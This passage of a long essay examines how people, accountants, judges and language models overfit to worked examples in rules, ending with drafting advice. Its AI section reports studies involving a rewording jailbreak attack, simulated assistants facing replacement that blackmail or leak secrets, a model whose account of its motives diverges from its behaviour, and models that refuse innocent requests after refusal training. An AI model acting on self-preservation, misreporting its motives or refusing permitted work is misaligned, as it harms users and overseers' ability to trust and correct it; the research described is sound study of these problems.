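The spread of the five scores is therefore worth keeping. Widely separated scores for one answer can help a person find a contradiction in the specification, though the grader may just have misread something. Macaulay wanted judges to report doubts about his code, but they would still have had to decide the case in front of them first. A grader in a test can withhold its score and identify the two passages that conflict.

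## How people overfit to examples

When a rule and its example conflict, courts usually follow the rule, but ordinary readers tend to follow the example. In *Do Written Instructions Need Examples?*, LeFevre and Dixon (1986) ran six experiments with inductive reasoning problems, in which the solver finds the pattern behind a set of items. Participants received written instructions and an example that used a different procedure. Most consistently followed the example and disregarded the instructions.

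People lean on examples even when the examples and the text don't conflict. *Learning from worked examples* (Segal, 1992) reports that students of programming languages, whose materials mixed explanations with worked examples, treated the examples as the main source of instruction rather than as illustrations of the text. Chief Justice Stuart complained that advocates in Allahabad did much the same.

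LeFevre and Dixon's participants were not clearly wrong to follow the example, though. The instructions and the example contradicted each other, and participants were not told which to trust. Copying an example is also easier than following a paragraph of instructions. To show that readers overfit, an experiment needs a rule and an example that agree.

### A test for overfitting

A reader has overfitted to an example if she has the rule and can understand it, but gives a new case the example's outcome even though the two cases differ in a fact that matters under the rule. For instance, a reader has overfitted if she has read the invented privacy rule and its example about a neighbour, and still refuses to give a patient the address of a dental practice.

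Narrowing is the opposite mistake, since the reader treats a new case as different from the example because of facts that do not matter.

One wrong answer is weak evidence that a reader overfit to an example, since the reader may have been careless or misunderstood a word in the rule. An experimenter has to compare cases that are equally easy to decide under the rule, some of which resemble an example whose outcome would be wrong for them. If people do worse on those cases, the resemblance is probably the cause.

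### Builders and Diggers

Allen and Brooks (1991) made this comparison in *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule*, using drawings of imaginary animals. Under one of their rules, an animal with at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body and spots) was a Builder, and any other animal was a Digger. Participants practised on eight animals, then classified eight new ones, each identical to a practice animal except for its spots.

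A six-legged animal with a round body and spots is a Builder, but its spotless twin is a Digger. A two-legged animal with a round body is a Digger with or without spots. Someone who used only the rule should have found both new spotted animals equally easy to classify. But participants were slower, less accurate or both when a new animal belonged to the opposite category from its twin.

*Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules* (Allen, 1990), the thesis from the same research, reports that participants usually noticed their mistakes at once. They had therefore not forgotten or abandoned the rule. They seem to have answered first from memory of the earlier animal and then used the rule as a check. When participants put accuracy first, they took much longer and still did worse on the misleading animals. Fewer than half of them mentioned resemblance to earlier animals when Allen asked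 why they had made errors.

This looks like a clear case of overfitting, but the misleading animals had two other disadvantages. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, drew attention to both:

- An animal with all three Builder features, or with none, is especially easy, because any two features settle its category. None of the misleading animals was of this kind.
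- The rule listed spots last. Changing the spots can change an animal's category only if its legs and body point in opposite directions. Anyone who checked the features in order therefore needed three steps for every misleading animal and only two for the others.

Either problem could have slowed a person on the misleading animals even if they had no memory of the practice animals. Thibaut and Gelaes repeated the experiment with 24 students, who had the rule on paper in front of them throughout. The effect disappeared when they moved spots to second place in the rule and left the especially easy animals out of the analysis.

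The effect returned in the second experiment, where each new animal differed from its twin in body shape instead of spots, which made the two look more alike. People can therefore overfit even when they can see a perfect rule, but perhaps only when the new case very closely resembles the old one. When the effect appears with these drawings, error rates can be 20 to 40 percentage points higher on the misleading animals.

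Allen also found a limit that matters more for law: the effect did not occur when participants read the animals' features as written lists instead of seeing pictures. He suggested that an earlier case can mislead people only if they remember it distinctly. A legal illustration is written, but it tells a short story rather than listing features. Most readers can picture Z's dog following A, and they may well remember it after they have forgotten the fourth explanation to the theft section. The experiments don't show whether such a story works more like a picture or a list.

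### Resemblance that should not matter

Allen and Brooks's rule may itself have encouraged people to think about resemblance. An animal was a Builder if it had at least two of three features, which amounts to being close enough to an ideal Builder with all three. Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002) raised this objection in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*. They also suspected that the rule was complicated enough to make some participants abandon it and rely on memory instead.

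One experiment with 91 students used geometric shapes and stricter rules. For one group, a shape was "good" if it had an upside-down triangle at the sides. For the other, it also needed a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top. Each student saw 12 shapes that fitted the rule, three times each, and then judged 96 new ones. Half of the new shapes closely resembled one of the 12. The other half differed from them in two further features that the rule did not mention, so a student who looked only at the features in the rule should have judged both halves equally well.

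With the one-feature rule, resemblance made no reliable difference to how accurately students judged the shapes or how quickly they accepted the good ones. These are the results for the three-feature rule, from the 42 students whose answers the researchers could use:

| New shape | Errors in 1,008 judgments | Average time, first block | Average time, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the rule, resembles an example | 46 | 1,166 ms | 902 ms |
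| Fits the rule, less like the examples | 61 | 1,276 ms | 939 ms |
| Breaks the rule, resembles an example | 92 | 1,056 ms | 732 ms |
| Breaks the rule, less like the examples | 107 | 1,166 ms | 780 ms |

Students wrongly rejected shapes that fit the rule more often when the shapes looked unfamiliar, and took longer to accept them. This is a small case of narrowing. There is no sign of overfitting in the stricter sense, because students were not more likely to accept a shape that broke the rule if it resembled an example. They made slightly fewer mistakes on those shapes, but the difference could easily be chance.

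Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, extended the work to four experiments and again found effects on both errors and speed. They concluded that people do not choose to attend to resemblance and cannot consciously stop. In Brumby and Hahn's *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017), participants made errors on only 5% to 9% of the shapes, so they were using the rule. In the first experiment, they accepted good shapes 62 milliseconds faster if the shapes resembled the examples. In another, the researchers told them after every answer whether it was right. Errors fell, but the difference in speed was 114 milliseconds and remained in the last block.

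Brumby and Hahn then tried to reproduce these results with a computer model that could judge each shape either by the rule or by its memory of the examples. Without feedback, the model roughly matched people's speed and overall error rate when it used memory 10% of the time. With feedback, it used memory less because memory led to mistakes, so its difference in speed was only 34 milliseconds. People had the same reason to ignore the examples, but the examples still influenced them.

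Allen's results suggest that people have more control than this. When he arranged the task so that earlier experience pointed to the wrong answer for nearly every animal, participants could stop relying on resemblance. Both findings may be right, since a person who knows her memory is misleading can refuse to act on it and still respond a fraction of a second more slowly. That delay is unimportant for someone applying a statute. The extra errors would matter, but in the 2002 experiment they came to 15 in about a thousand judgments.

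### The general and the tumour

Experiments on problem-solving have mostly looked at people who learn an example too narrowly to apply it elsewhere. In a well-known series, Gick and Holyoak gave participants a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force, so he divides his army into small groups that arrive from all sides at once. Participants then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The doctor can aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

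Many people who had just read about the general did not think of this until the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Then they applied it well. They had understood the example, but had evidently remembered it as a story about armies.

In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) looked for ways to help people find the principle themselves. They first gave participants a single story. They asked some to summarise it and gave others a statement of the principle or a diagram with it, but none of this helped much. Then they gave people two stories with the same solution in different settings and asked them to describe what the stories had in common. Participants often worked out the principle, and those who described it best were the most likely to work out how to cure the patient. Adding the statement or diagram was also very helpful when people had two stories.

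The failure with one story is awkward for anyone who writes rules, because a general statement followed by a single example is probably the most common arrangement. But Gick and Holyoak's participants had no reason to think that the statement applied to the next problem. A magistrate hearing a theft case knows she must apply the section on theft. She will not need a hint to look at its illustrations, though she may misjudge how broadly they apply.

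What people do with an example also affects how much they can use it later. In five experiments, Needham and Begg (*Problem-oriented training promotes spontaneous analogical transfer*, 1991) asked some participants to solve or explain a training problem before hearing the answer, and asked others to study the same passage to remember it. The first group more often used the solution on a new problem without a hint, while studying for memory helped people remember the passage itself. A law student who memorises sixteen illustrations of theft for an examination is studying the way the second group did.

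### Accountants and their examples

Accounting is much closer to legal work than sorting animals is. Accountants read a standard, look at its examples, and decide how to treat a transaction that may not quite match any of them. The International Accounting Standards Board publishes illustrative examples alongside its standards but not as part of them, while its US counterpart treats examples as an integral part of its standards.

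Clor‐proell and Nelson (2007), in *Accounting Standards, Implementation Guidance, and Example‐Based Reasoning*, studied affirmative examples, which describe a transaction that qualifies for a certain treatment, and counter-examples, which describe one that does not. In an invented case, a standard lets a seller record revenue once a customer has accepted the goods. An affirmative example could describe a customer who has signed for a machine, and a counter-example could describe one who is still testing it. An accountant applying this standard has a client that sold a machine to a customer who signed for it but may return it within a month.

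In the first experiment, MBA students judged whether a company should recognise an item in its income statement, which shows its profit. Some had a case about revenue and others a case about an expense. Within each group, some saw an affirmative example and others a counter-example. The students tended to treat their case the same way as the example they had seen.

Overfitting to examples can raise or lower a company's reported profit. An affirmative example about revenue makes an accountant readier to record revenue now, which raises profit, while one about an expense makes the accountant readier to record the expense, which lowers it. A standard-setter's choice between the two kinds of example may make companies' accounting more aggressive or more cautious, even if the wording of the standard stays the same.

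The second experiment used more experienced practitioners and added a third group, which saw both an affirmative example and a counter-example. This group responded as if they had seen only the affirmative example, though one might expect the two to cancel out, or at least to make people look for the fact that separates them.

This result is less hopeful than Gick and Holyoak's, but the tasks differed. Gick and Holyoak's stories had the same solution, and participants had to write down what the stories had in common. The accountants had examples with opposite outcomes, and seeing both evidently did not make them work out the difference. The result should worry drafters who rely on contrast pairs, though it comes from one experiment on a single kind of judgment.

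Capps, Koonce and White (2017), in *Example-Based Reasoning and Fact-Weighting Guidance in Accounting Standards*, tested fact-weighting guidance, a possible remedy that some standards already include. This guidance states which facts of a transaction matter more than others. In the invented case, it might give a right to return the machine more weight than a signature on delivery. The guidance made people who prepare accounts less inclined to favour the treatment in the example, but it did not remove the tendency. The preparers were also not fully aware of how it had affected their judgments.

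According to the abstract of an earlier conference version, *Fact-Weighting Guidance and the Biasing Effect of Examples in Accounting Standards*, participants classifying an ambiguous transaction focused too much on the facts it shared with the example. The guidance moved their judgments in the right direction, but they still gave the shared facts too much weight. Someone in this position can know that the right of return is the important fact and still be reassured by the signature.

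### When following an example is reasonable

The accounting results do not clearly show overfitting. The rule does not settle ambiguous cases, so nobody can say that a participant ignored it. The standard-setter also presumably chose the example to guide people in such cases. If an accountant becomes more willing to record revenue after reading that a similar company may do so, she has learned something about what the standard-setter wants.

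Tenenbaum, then a psychologist at Stanford, gives this defence a mathematical basis. He argues that following a rule and judging by similarity to examples are both special cases of Bayesian inference, in which a person revises the probability of each possible explanation as evidence comes in. On this account, a reader who sticks closely to the examples may be drawing the right conclusion from very little evidence.

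The address rule can show how this works, with invented numbers. Suppose a reader thinks that the rule may cover 20 kinds of request, or only the five of them that concern neighbours. The wording favours the broad reading, so she begins 90% sure of it. She assumes that the drafter picked each example at random from the requests that the rule covers. Any particular request about a neighbour then had a one in five chance of being picked if the narrow reading is right, and only a one in 20 chance if the broad one is. Each example about a neighbour therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow reading by four:

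| Examples, all about neighbours | Probability of the broad reading |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 69% |
| Two | 36% |
| Three | 12% |

This reader has narrowed the rule without reasoning badly, because three examples about neighbours would be an odd coincidence if the rule covered everybody. The Lahore judges who confined section 106 to cases like its two illustrations could have made a similar argument.

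The weak point is the assumption about how the drafter picked the examples. If he used whatever came to mind first, and that was always neighbours, the examples were equally likely under both readings, and she should have stayed at 90%. The same inference can therefore be sensible with one document and wrong with another, and a reader seldom knows how a drafter worked. OpenAI has said that its examples often lie near a decision boundary, so they are not a random sample. A reader who knows this should not assume that a cluster of similar examples shows everything the principle covers.

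That defence doesn't apply to the experiments with animals and shapes, because participants knew the rule, the rule gave the right answer every time, and resemblance to the earlier drawings added no information. In Hahn and colleagues' experiments, resemblance made people do worse.

The judgments of the practitioners who saw both kinds of accounting example are also hard to defend. If a counter-example alone gives an accountant a reason to hesitate, it should still give her some reason when an affirmative example appears beside it. The affirmative example may have resembled the case more closely, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. But if the result holds up, those practitioners ignored information that the standard-setter had given them.

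### From students and accountants to judges

Most participants in these experiments were students, and many had to answer as fast as they could. A judge has more time and must give written reasons that a higher court may read. She also hears from opposing lawyers, one of whom will usually want to explain why an illustration does not fit. In *Shambu Nath Mehra*, the Supreme Court of India declined to let an illustration decide a case that closely resembled it.

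Officials who work through dozens of files a day, without opposing lawyers, are in a position more like the participants'. Experience may not do much to keep them from overfitting. Clor-Proell and Nelson's more experienced practitioners still followed examples, and Allen thought that practice may make people rely more on similarity to earlier cases when they remember the material well. An official who has applied an example 500 times may stop checking whether the reason behind it applies.

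Experiments with judges have mostly tested precedents rather than examples written by a rule's author. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international criminal tribunal. They varied a precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, but it was weak, so this does not show that judges ignore decided cases. The irrelevant facts had a large effect, yet the judges' written reasons did not mention them. This suggests that the written reasons are a poor guide to what influenced the judges, much as the accountants could not fully tell how guidance had affected their judgments.

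The closest research on lay readers concerns lists. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022) asked 4,500 people in the United States and a group of law students how they would read short hypothetical rules. The answers broadly fitted *ejusdem generis*, the canon under which a list narrows the general term that follows it. Ordinary people apparently read lists this way without legal training, but they may read a story about A and Z differently.

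Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which lawyers or members of the public read the same statute with and without its illustrations. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. A researcher could give every participant the Indian definition of theft, and give half of them the illustration in which A takes his own watch back from a jeweller by force and does not commit theft. All participants would then decide whether A commits theft if he openly takes the jeweller's own watch by force and means to keep it. He does, because the watch is not his. If participants who saw the illustration answered that he does not more often than those who didn't see it, they would have met all three conditions for overfitting.

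## How language models overfit to examples

Experiments on examples are much easier to run with language models than with people. A researcher can show a model a rule with its examples, then delete the examples and ask again, without the first attempt affecting the second. Several teams have made roughly this kind of comparison since 2025. Most of them measured whether examples help, not whether a model copies incidental facts from them. A model can score better overall with examples and still get some cases wrong because they resemble an example.

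### A coding manual with and without its examples

In *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025) gave six leading models of the time a manual that human experts use to classify what mathematics teachers say in class. The manual defines six "talk moves", such as restating a pupil's idea or pressing a pupil for reasons, and gives 3 to 13 annotated examples of each. The models labelled more than 10,000 remarks by teachers. The table shows their agreement with the human experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

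| Model | No examples | One per move | Three per move | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| o3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The outer columns give the cleanest comparison, because both of those prompts included the manual's definitions. Examples clearly helped four of the models. They can help reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, and it gained the most. GPT-5 and o3 are also reasoning models, but they gained little or nothing on this measure. GPT-5 did rise from 0.53 to 0.59 on another measure, which combines the share of real moves a model finds with the share of its labels that are right.

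The examples helped much more with some moves than with others. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.5 found only 13% of the remarks meant to keep the whole class together. With all the examples it found 55%, and more of its labels were right. The definition alone had evidently given the model too narrow an idea of the category, and the examples widened it. For remarks that press a pupil for reasons, the model's idea of the category was too broad. It found nearly all of them, but only 20% of the remarks it labelled this way belonged there. The full set of examples showed what belongs in the category but did little to teach the model what to exclude, raising that share to just 24%.

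These scores do not separate errors caused by resemblance to an example from other errors. The uneven number of examples per move may also have affected the scores. Research in 2021 and 2022 found that the answers of GPT-3 and similar models could depend on the order of the examples, and that these models tended to favour labels that appeared last or most often. Those models are several generations old, and current ones may behave differently. But if any of the six favoured frequent labels, a move with 13 examples would have had an advantage over a move with 3, regardless of what the examples contained.

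### Four examples added to a definition

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, asked how much of a concept one model can convey to another in words. They used 1,270 criteria for judging texts, from whether a joke ends with a surprise to whether a story's invented world is coherent. They measured how well a concept gets across as follows:

1. A model called the transmitter receives a prompt that states the criterion, and labels a set of texts yes or no.
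2. A second model, the receiver, sees the texts and the labels but not the prompt. It writes a prompt that it thinks would have produced those labels.
3. The transmitter labels new texts twice, once with the original prompt and once with the receiver's.
4. The researchers compare the two sets of labels. The more closely they match, the more of the concept the receiver has recovered.

The comparison uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much can be learned about one set of labels from the other. If a criterion divides the texts evenly, perfect agreement gives 1 bit and chance agreement gives 0. Agreement on 90% of texts gives about 0.53 bits, and agreement on 63% gives about 0.05. The researchers planted rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark, to find the highest recovery achievable in practice. They also shuffled the labels to find a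 floor.

For 449 of the criteria, they then added four examples to the definition, two texts that the transmitter had labelled yes and two that it had labelled no. The other 821 criteria had no examples in this comparison. The paper calls the 449 "bounded", meaning that even much larger models would probably fail to convey them fully. But it counts only 65 bounded criteria elsewhere, so the 449 presumably include some that are not.

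The examples made almost no difference. Recovery rose by 0.006 bits with the two larger transmitters, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-70B, and fell slightly with three smaller ones. From a baseline of 63% agreement, that gain is less than one percentage point. The gain exceeded the usual noise for 42 criteria with Qwen and 43 with Llama, but only four criteria were in both groups, about as many as expected by chance. If the examples had captured something about those criteria that the definitions missed, the two groups should have overlapped more.

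The four texts were chosen at random, so better ones might have helped. But Spangher and colleagues tried nine other ways of choosing or writing examples, and using real texts with the transmitter's own labels still worked best. When the transmitter invented examples for the bounded criteria, recovery rose a little with two models and fell with two others.

The method could also have hidden a benefit of examples, because the receiver had to express what it learned as a rule, which would lose anything that an example can show but a rule cannot state. The researchers therefore ran another version in which the receiver could include examples in the prompt it wrote. Recovery fell from 0.036 to 0.022 bits with Qwen and from 0.043 to 0.030 bits with Llama.

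This is a serious result for anyone who expects examples to convey what words cannot, but there are good reasons not to apply it directly to rules of conduct. The transmitter labeled the examples itself, so the labels reflected only what it already thought. An example in an AI specification gives a model someone else's decision. A model that would have refused to give a shopkeeper a list of shoplifting methods learns something if OpenAI's drafters say it should provide one. Random texts are also unlikely to fall near a boundary, where OpenAI wants its examples to be. The criteria concern the qualities of a text, many of them matters of taste, whereas a rule of conduct concerns how a model should respond to a person's request.

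### Detailed rules against simple rules with cases

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied a question from law to rules of conduct. It compared a long safety code, containing objectives, rules, defaults and style guidelines, with a very short one accompanied by illustrative cases. The short code required little more than that an answer reflect well on social norms and the law.

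They first put each text in three models' context and sent the models harmful requests. In the hardest test, another model kept rewording each request to get past a refusal. The table shows how often this attack succeeded.

| Model | No safety text | Detailed code | Short code with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 78% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 34% | 59% | 55% |
| Deepthought-8B | 84% | 56% | 48% |

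The short code with cases did better than the detailed code every time. But both Llama models resisted the attack best with no safety text, so either code made them less safe, and the short code with cases just did less harm. Deepthought, the only reasoning model of the three, was safer with either code than with none.

The detailed code also made all three models less helpful with innocent requests. Jin and colleagues suggest that it led them to fixate on alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. Treating such a word as decisive is much the same mistake as overfitting to an example, although here the cause was a list of rules.

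The researchers then trained the two smaller models, Llama and Deepthought, on answers to about 500 harmful requests. One set of answers reasoned from the detailed code, another reasoned from the short code with cases, and a third repeated the same one-sentence refusal. The answers based on cases again did better than those based on the detailed code. The rewording attack succeeded against Llama 30% of the time after training on the former and 38% after training on the latter, though for Deepthought the rates were 79% and 80%. Training on the repeated refusal lowered Deepthought's rate to 51%, but both models also began to refuse many innocent requests because they had learned to refuse without learning when to do so.

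Training on examples that all end in refusal need not have this effect. In their final method, Jin and colleagues rewarded models for refusing harmful requests only if they also gave some reasoning, and penalised them for drifting far from their original behaviour. Every training request was one the models should refuse. Yet after training, Llama answered 89.1% of a set of safe requests, up from 88.0%, and Deepthought answered 91.2%, up from 88.8%. The penalty for drifting probably helped, along with the reasoning.

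None of this isolates the effect of the cases, because the rule text changed at the same time. The short code might have done just as well without them. A clean experiment would need four versions of the specification: the detailed code and the short code, each with and without the same cases. A developer that already has a specification could use just two, training one copy of a model on data from the full document and another on data from the document without its examples.

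### Explanations, subrules and titles

Researchers have come closer to that design with explanations than with examples. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen 3.6-27B produce its own training data from a specification adapted from Claude's constitution. The model wrote the tasks and marking rubrics, answered the tasks with the specification in its context, judged the answers, and trained on the best. In simulations where an email assistant facing replacement could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die, the model's rate of misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8%.

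The researchers then changed the specification the model saw while writing its answers. One version explained the values behind each principle, another replaced the explanations with more specific subrules, and a third kept only the titles. The explanations and subrules came from specifications that Li and colleagues had written for an earlier study of how training on such documents generalises. The version with subrules reduced misconduct about as much as the one with explanations, and the version with only titles reduced it less.

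Zhang and colleagues conclude that detailed explanations help a model generalise, in line with what Kutasov and colleagues found at Anthropic. The comparison with the titles seems to support this. But if subrules have the same effect, the benefit may come from any kind of detail rather than from reasons specifically. The three versions differ in how they explain and elaborate the principles. None of them tests worked examples, so a drafter cannot tell from these results whether adding some would help.

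The model had to write the training tasks in contrast pairs, two closely matched tasks that differed in one key fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action, so that the right behaviour differed too. The final set had 7,137 pairs. A model trained on only one half of a pair could easily link the outcome to the setting. When it sees both halves, it has to use the authorisation to tell them apart, because everything else is the same.

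It's unclear how much the pairing contributed. The researchers also trained the model on its own answers to simpler, unpaired tasks, and misconduct fell only to 11.6%. But the model had written those tasks without using rubrics or the specification, and hadn't checked or revised them, so the lack of pairing is just one of several possible explanations for the smaller drop. The checking clearly mattered. When the researchers used first drafts of the paired tasks in a related form of training, misconduct was 20.3% instead of 9.0%.

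### When training examples contradict the principle

Before training a model on examples of its intended behaviour, Li and colleagues trained it on documents that explained the reasons for that behaviour, an extra stage known as midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) repeats the approach on a larger scale and confirms that midtraining can affect what a model learns from later examples. When those examples were ambiguous, the model followed the charter from its midtraining 90% of the time.

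A small amount of later training data that conflicted with the charter removed the effect. When asked about its motives, the model still described the ones in the charter, so its account of itself no longer matched what it did. The people in LeFevre and Dixon's experiments also followed an example over the instructions it contradicted, but they had both in front of them, whereas the model had the conflicting examples only as training data.

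This does not quite show that examples are stronger than principles, because the conflicting data came last and later training may outweigh earlier training. A developer could check by reversing the order or mixing the two kinds of data. For now, developers can expect an explanation learned early to give limited protection against a few bad examples learned later. Asking a model what it values is also a poor way to find out whether those examples have affected it.

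### Models as interpreters

A grader has to interpret a rule before applying it to an answer. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how much models disagree when they do this. They asked five models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules from an early version of Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that requires an answer to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

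The researchers measured disagreement as entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of judges who give each verdict. The entropy is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

They then took the five rules with the most disagreement and tested them on 5,000 conversations. The judges received each rule either alone or with one of twelve instructions on how to interpret it, such as to read it narrowly or to read it broadly. Most of the instructions were adapted from legal canons. For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges received the rule alone. Most of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

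When given rules without examples, all five models tended to read them broadly, though most read a few narrowly, such as one against offending non-Western cultural traditions. This is some reassurance to a drafter who worries about narrow readings, but adding an example to a rule may lead a model to read it more narrowly.

He and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules. For this they used a single judge model, which applied each rule under the twelve interpretive instructions in turn, as if it were twelve different judges. Another model proposed small revisions, and the researchers kept the ones that reduced disagreement, after seven people had checked whether the meaning had changed much. These are the results for five rules on the same 5,000 conversations:

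| Original rule (shortened) | Revised rule (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture | Do not promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy | Do not infringe anyone's privacy | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought | Contain nothing that violates freedom of thought | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
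| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

An average of 0.413 is about what would result if one out of twelve dissented in every conversation. After the revision, the average fell to what would result if this happened in only about one conversation in twelve.

The first three revisions probably succeeded partly because they require less. Judges could easily disagree about whether a soup recipe complies with the original rule, since it does nothing to oppose torture. They would all pass it under the new rule because it obviously does not condone torture. The new rule may be better for a chatbot, but it imposes a different duty. He et al. acknowledge that judges can agree without having understood what the rule's author wanted. Five graders would also agree perfectly if they all overfit to the same example.

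### The institutions that AI training lacks

The experiments support a broader argument about law. He and colleagues begin with a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. A passenger had told the robot that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, the robot locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there would do more harm. Both decisions were arguably consistent with the laws, which had no rule for deciding which kind of harm should count for more.

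Statutes are often just as vague, but He and colleagues argue that legal systems have institutions to limit the damage. Agencies turn broad statutes into detailed regulations, legislatures amend provisions that have caused trouble, and courts can strike down laws that are too vague. Judges rely on canons of interpretation, earlier decisions, a ranking of laws to settle conflicts, and records of what legislators intended, and higher courts review how judges have used these.

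Constitutional AI, by comparison, is a training method in which a model criticises and ranks answers using principles from a written constitution. In its original form, the method picks a principle at random for each answer and does not check whether it applies. The model may treat "harm" as physical injury in one case and include hurt feelings in the next, without anyone noticing. Its judgments then become training data, so the new model's behaviour is inconsistent too. On this view, the vagueness of the principles is less of a problem than the lack of anyone responsible for settling what they mean.

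Some of this is less true of current specifications. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority and revises its Model Spec often, and the rubrics in its Model Spec Evals record how particular cases should be decided. Legal institutions can fail at the same task. The US Supreme Court tried four times to apply the list of violent felonies in the Armed Career Criminal Act before it gave up.

Appeals are harder to replace. Mehra, the clerk convicted over his railway fares, had a strong reason to argue to a higher court that an illustration did not fit his case. When a grader marks down a good answer because it differs from an example in some incidental way, the model that wrote it will not contest the grade, and the user who would have benefited from the answer never finds out, so someone at the company has to look for the error.

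### Changing one fact at a time

One way to look for overfitting is to change the facts of an example one by one. The invented rule against disclosing a private person's personal information, with its example about a neighbour's home address, can illustrate this.

The model must be able to disclose the information, or its refusal will mean nothing. The tester can therefore give it a contact list with entries for a neighbour, a former colleague and the dental practice next door, all invented. The test has three requests:

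- The original request is for the neighbour's home address, which the model should withhold.
- In the next, the neighbour becomes a former colleague. This fact is irrelevant under the rule, so the model should still withhold the address.
- In the last, the user wants the address of the dental practice. This fact is relevant, because a dental practice is not a private person, so the model should give the address.

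If the model handles the original request correctly, the other two answers can form four patterns:

| Colleague's address | Dental practice's address | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Given | The model is applying the rule |
| Given | Given | It has narrowed the rule to neighbours |
| Withheld | Withheld | It is refusing to give any address |
| Given | Withheld | It is protecting whatever is next door |

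Both changes are necessary, because a model that refuses everything would pass if only irrelevant facts changed, and a model that answers whenever a request differs from the example would pass if only relevant facts changed. The tester can also change the kind of information requested, by asking for the neighbour's telephone number, but should do so in a separate request so that it is clear which change altered the answer.

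An error alone does not show that the example is to blame, since the model may have learned to guard addresses during training. The tester should repeat every request with the rule alone. If the model withholds the colleague's address in 96 of 100 differently worded requests with only the rule, but in 80 of 100 with the example added, the example has probably narrowed the rule, because chance would rarely produce a gap of that size. The wording should vary because running one prompt 100 times would mostly show how the model reacts to that prompt.

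A stronger check is to rewrite the example so that the user asks for a former colleague's address instead of a neighbour's. If the model now protects colleagues and becomes careless about neighbours, its mistakes depend on the facts of the example. If it makes the same mistakes as before, they have another cause.

The same requests can test a trained model that no longer sees the specification. The tester compares two copies of the model, one trained on data generated with the example and one trained on data generated without the example. To test a grader, the tester also writes the answers, one that discloses the information and one that withholds it, and checks whether the scores change when only an irrelevant fact changes. In every version of the test, the tester should record what the model does rather than rely on its explanation of the rule.

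The test works only where the rule gives a clear answer, and the rule gives none if the user asks what time the neighbour leaves for work. But if adding the example changes a model's answer to that question, the drafter learns that the example is settling a point the rule leaves open, and can decide whether to settle it in the example.

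## Choosing and writing examples

Few drafters test their examples on readers. They learn from experience which ones mislead, and some have written down what they learned. Their advice is largely consistent on how to write an example, but less so on which cases to choose.

### Advice from drafters

The ACT Parliamentary Counsel's Office's *Drafting Practice Guide* (2024), a manual for drafters of Australian Capital Territory statutes, recommends examples for complex or technical provisions, especially for readers without legal training. An example may show a case the provision covers, a case it doesn't cover, or both. The Territory's law on plastic products gives both for the word "supply". A restaurant that gives a customer a plastic container for leftovers has supplied it, but a parent who gives a child a plastic fork for a packed lunch has not. The office also has drafters label some examples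 with the paragraph they illustrate, because a reader could mistake an example of the last paragraph for an example of the whole section.

Paul O'Brien's *Use and Misuse of Examples* (2005) gives the view of a parliamentary counsel in Victoria, where an example may extend a provision but not limit it. O'Brien believed that an example there prevails over a provision it contradicts. The rule does not give examples that much force, but his reading explains his caution. He advised against examples of somebody committing an offence, because they usually leave out the defences.

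His illustration was a 2002 bill from Victoria, Australia, which made it an offence to do anything with the intention of causing a major disruption to a property auction. In one example, Fred interrupts an auction to announce a football score. The auctioneer loses her concentration but soon resumes, so this is not a major disruption. In the other, Harry sets off a stink bomb and bidding stops for 30 minutes. He has committed an offence.

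O'Brien objected that Harry might have a defence, though he found it hard to think of one. The example also doesn't mention Harry's intention, although the offence requires intention. It makes a poor contrast pair with Fred's because the two men differ in what they did, their likely motives and how long they stopped the auction. A stink bomb whose smell blew away in a minute would have shown whether the length of the interruption was the deciding factor. The final Act includes neither example.

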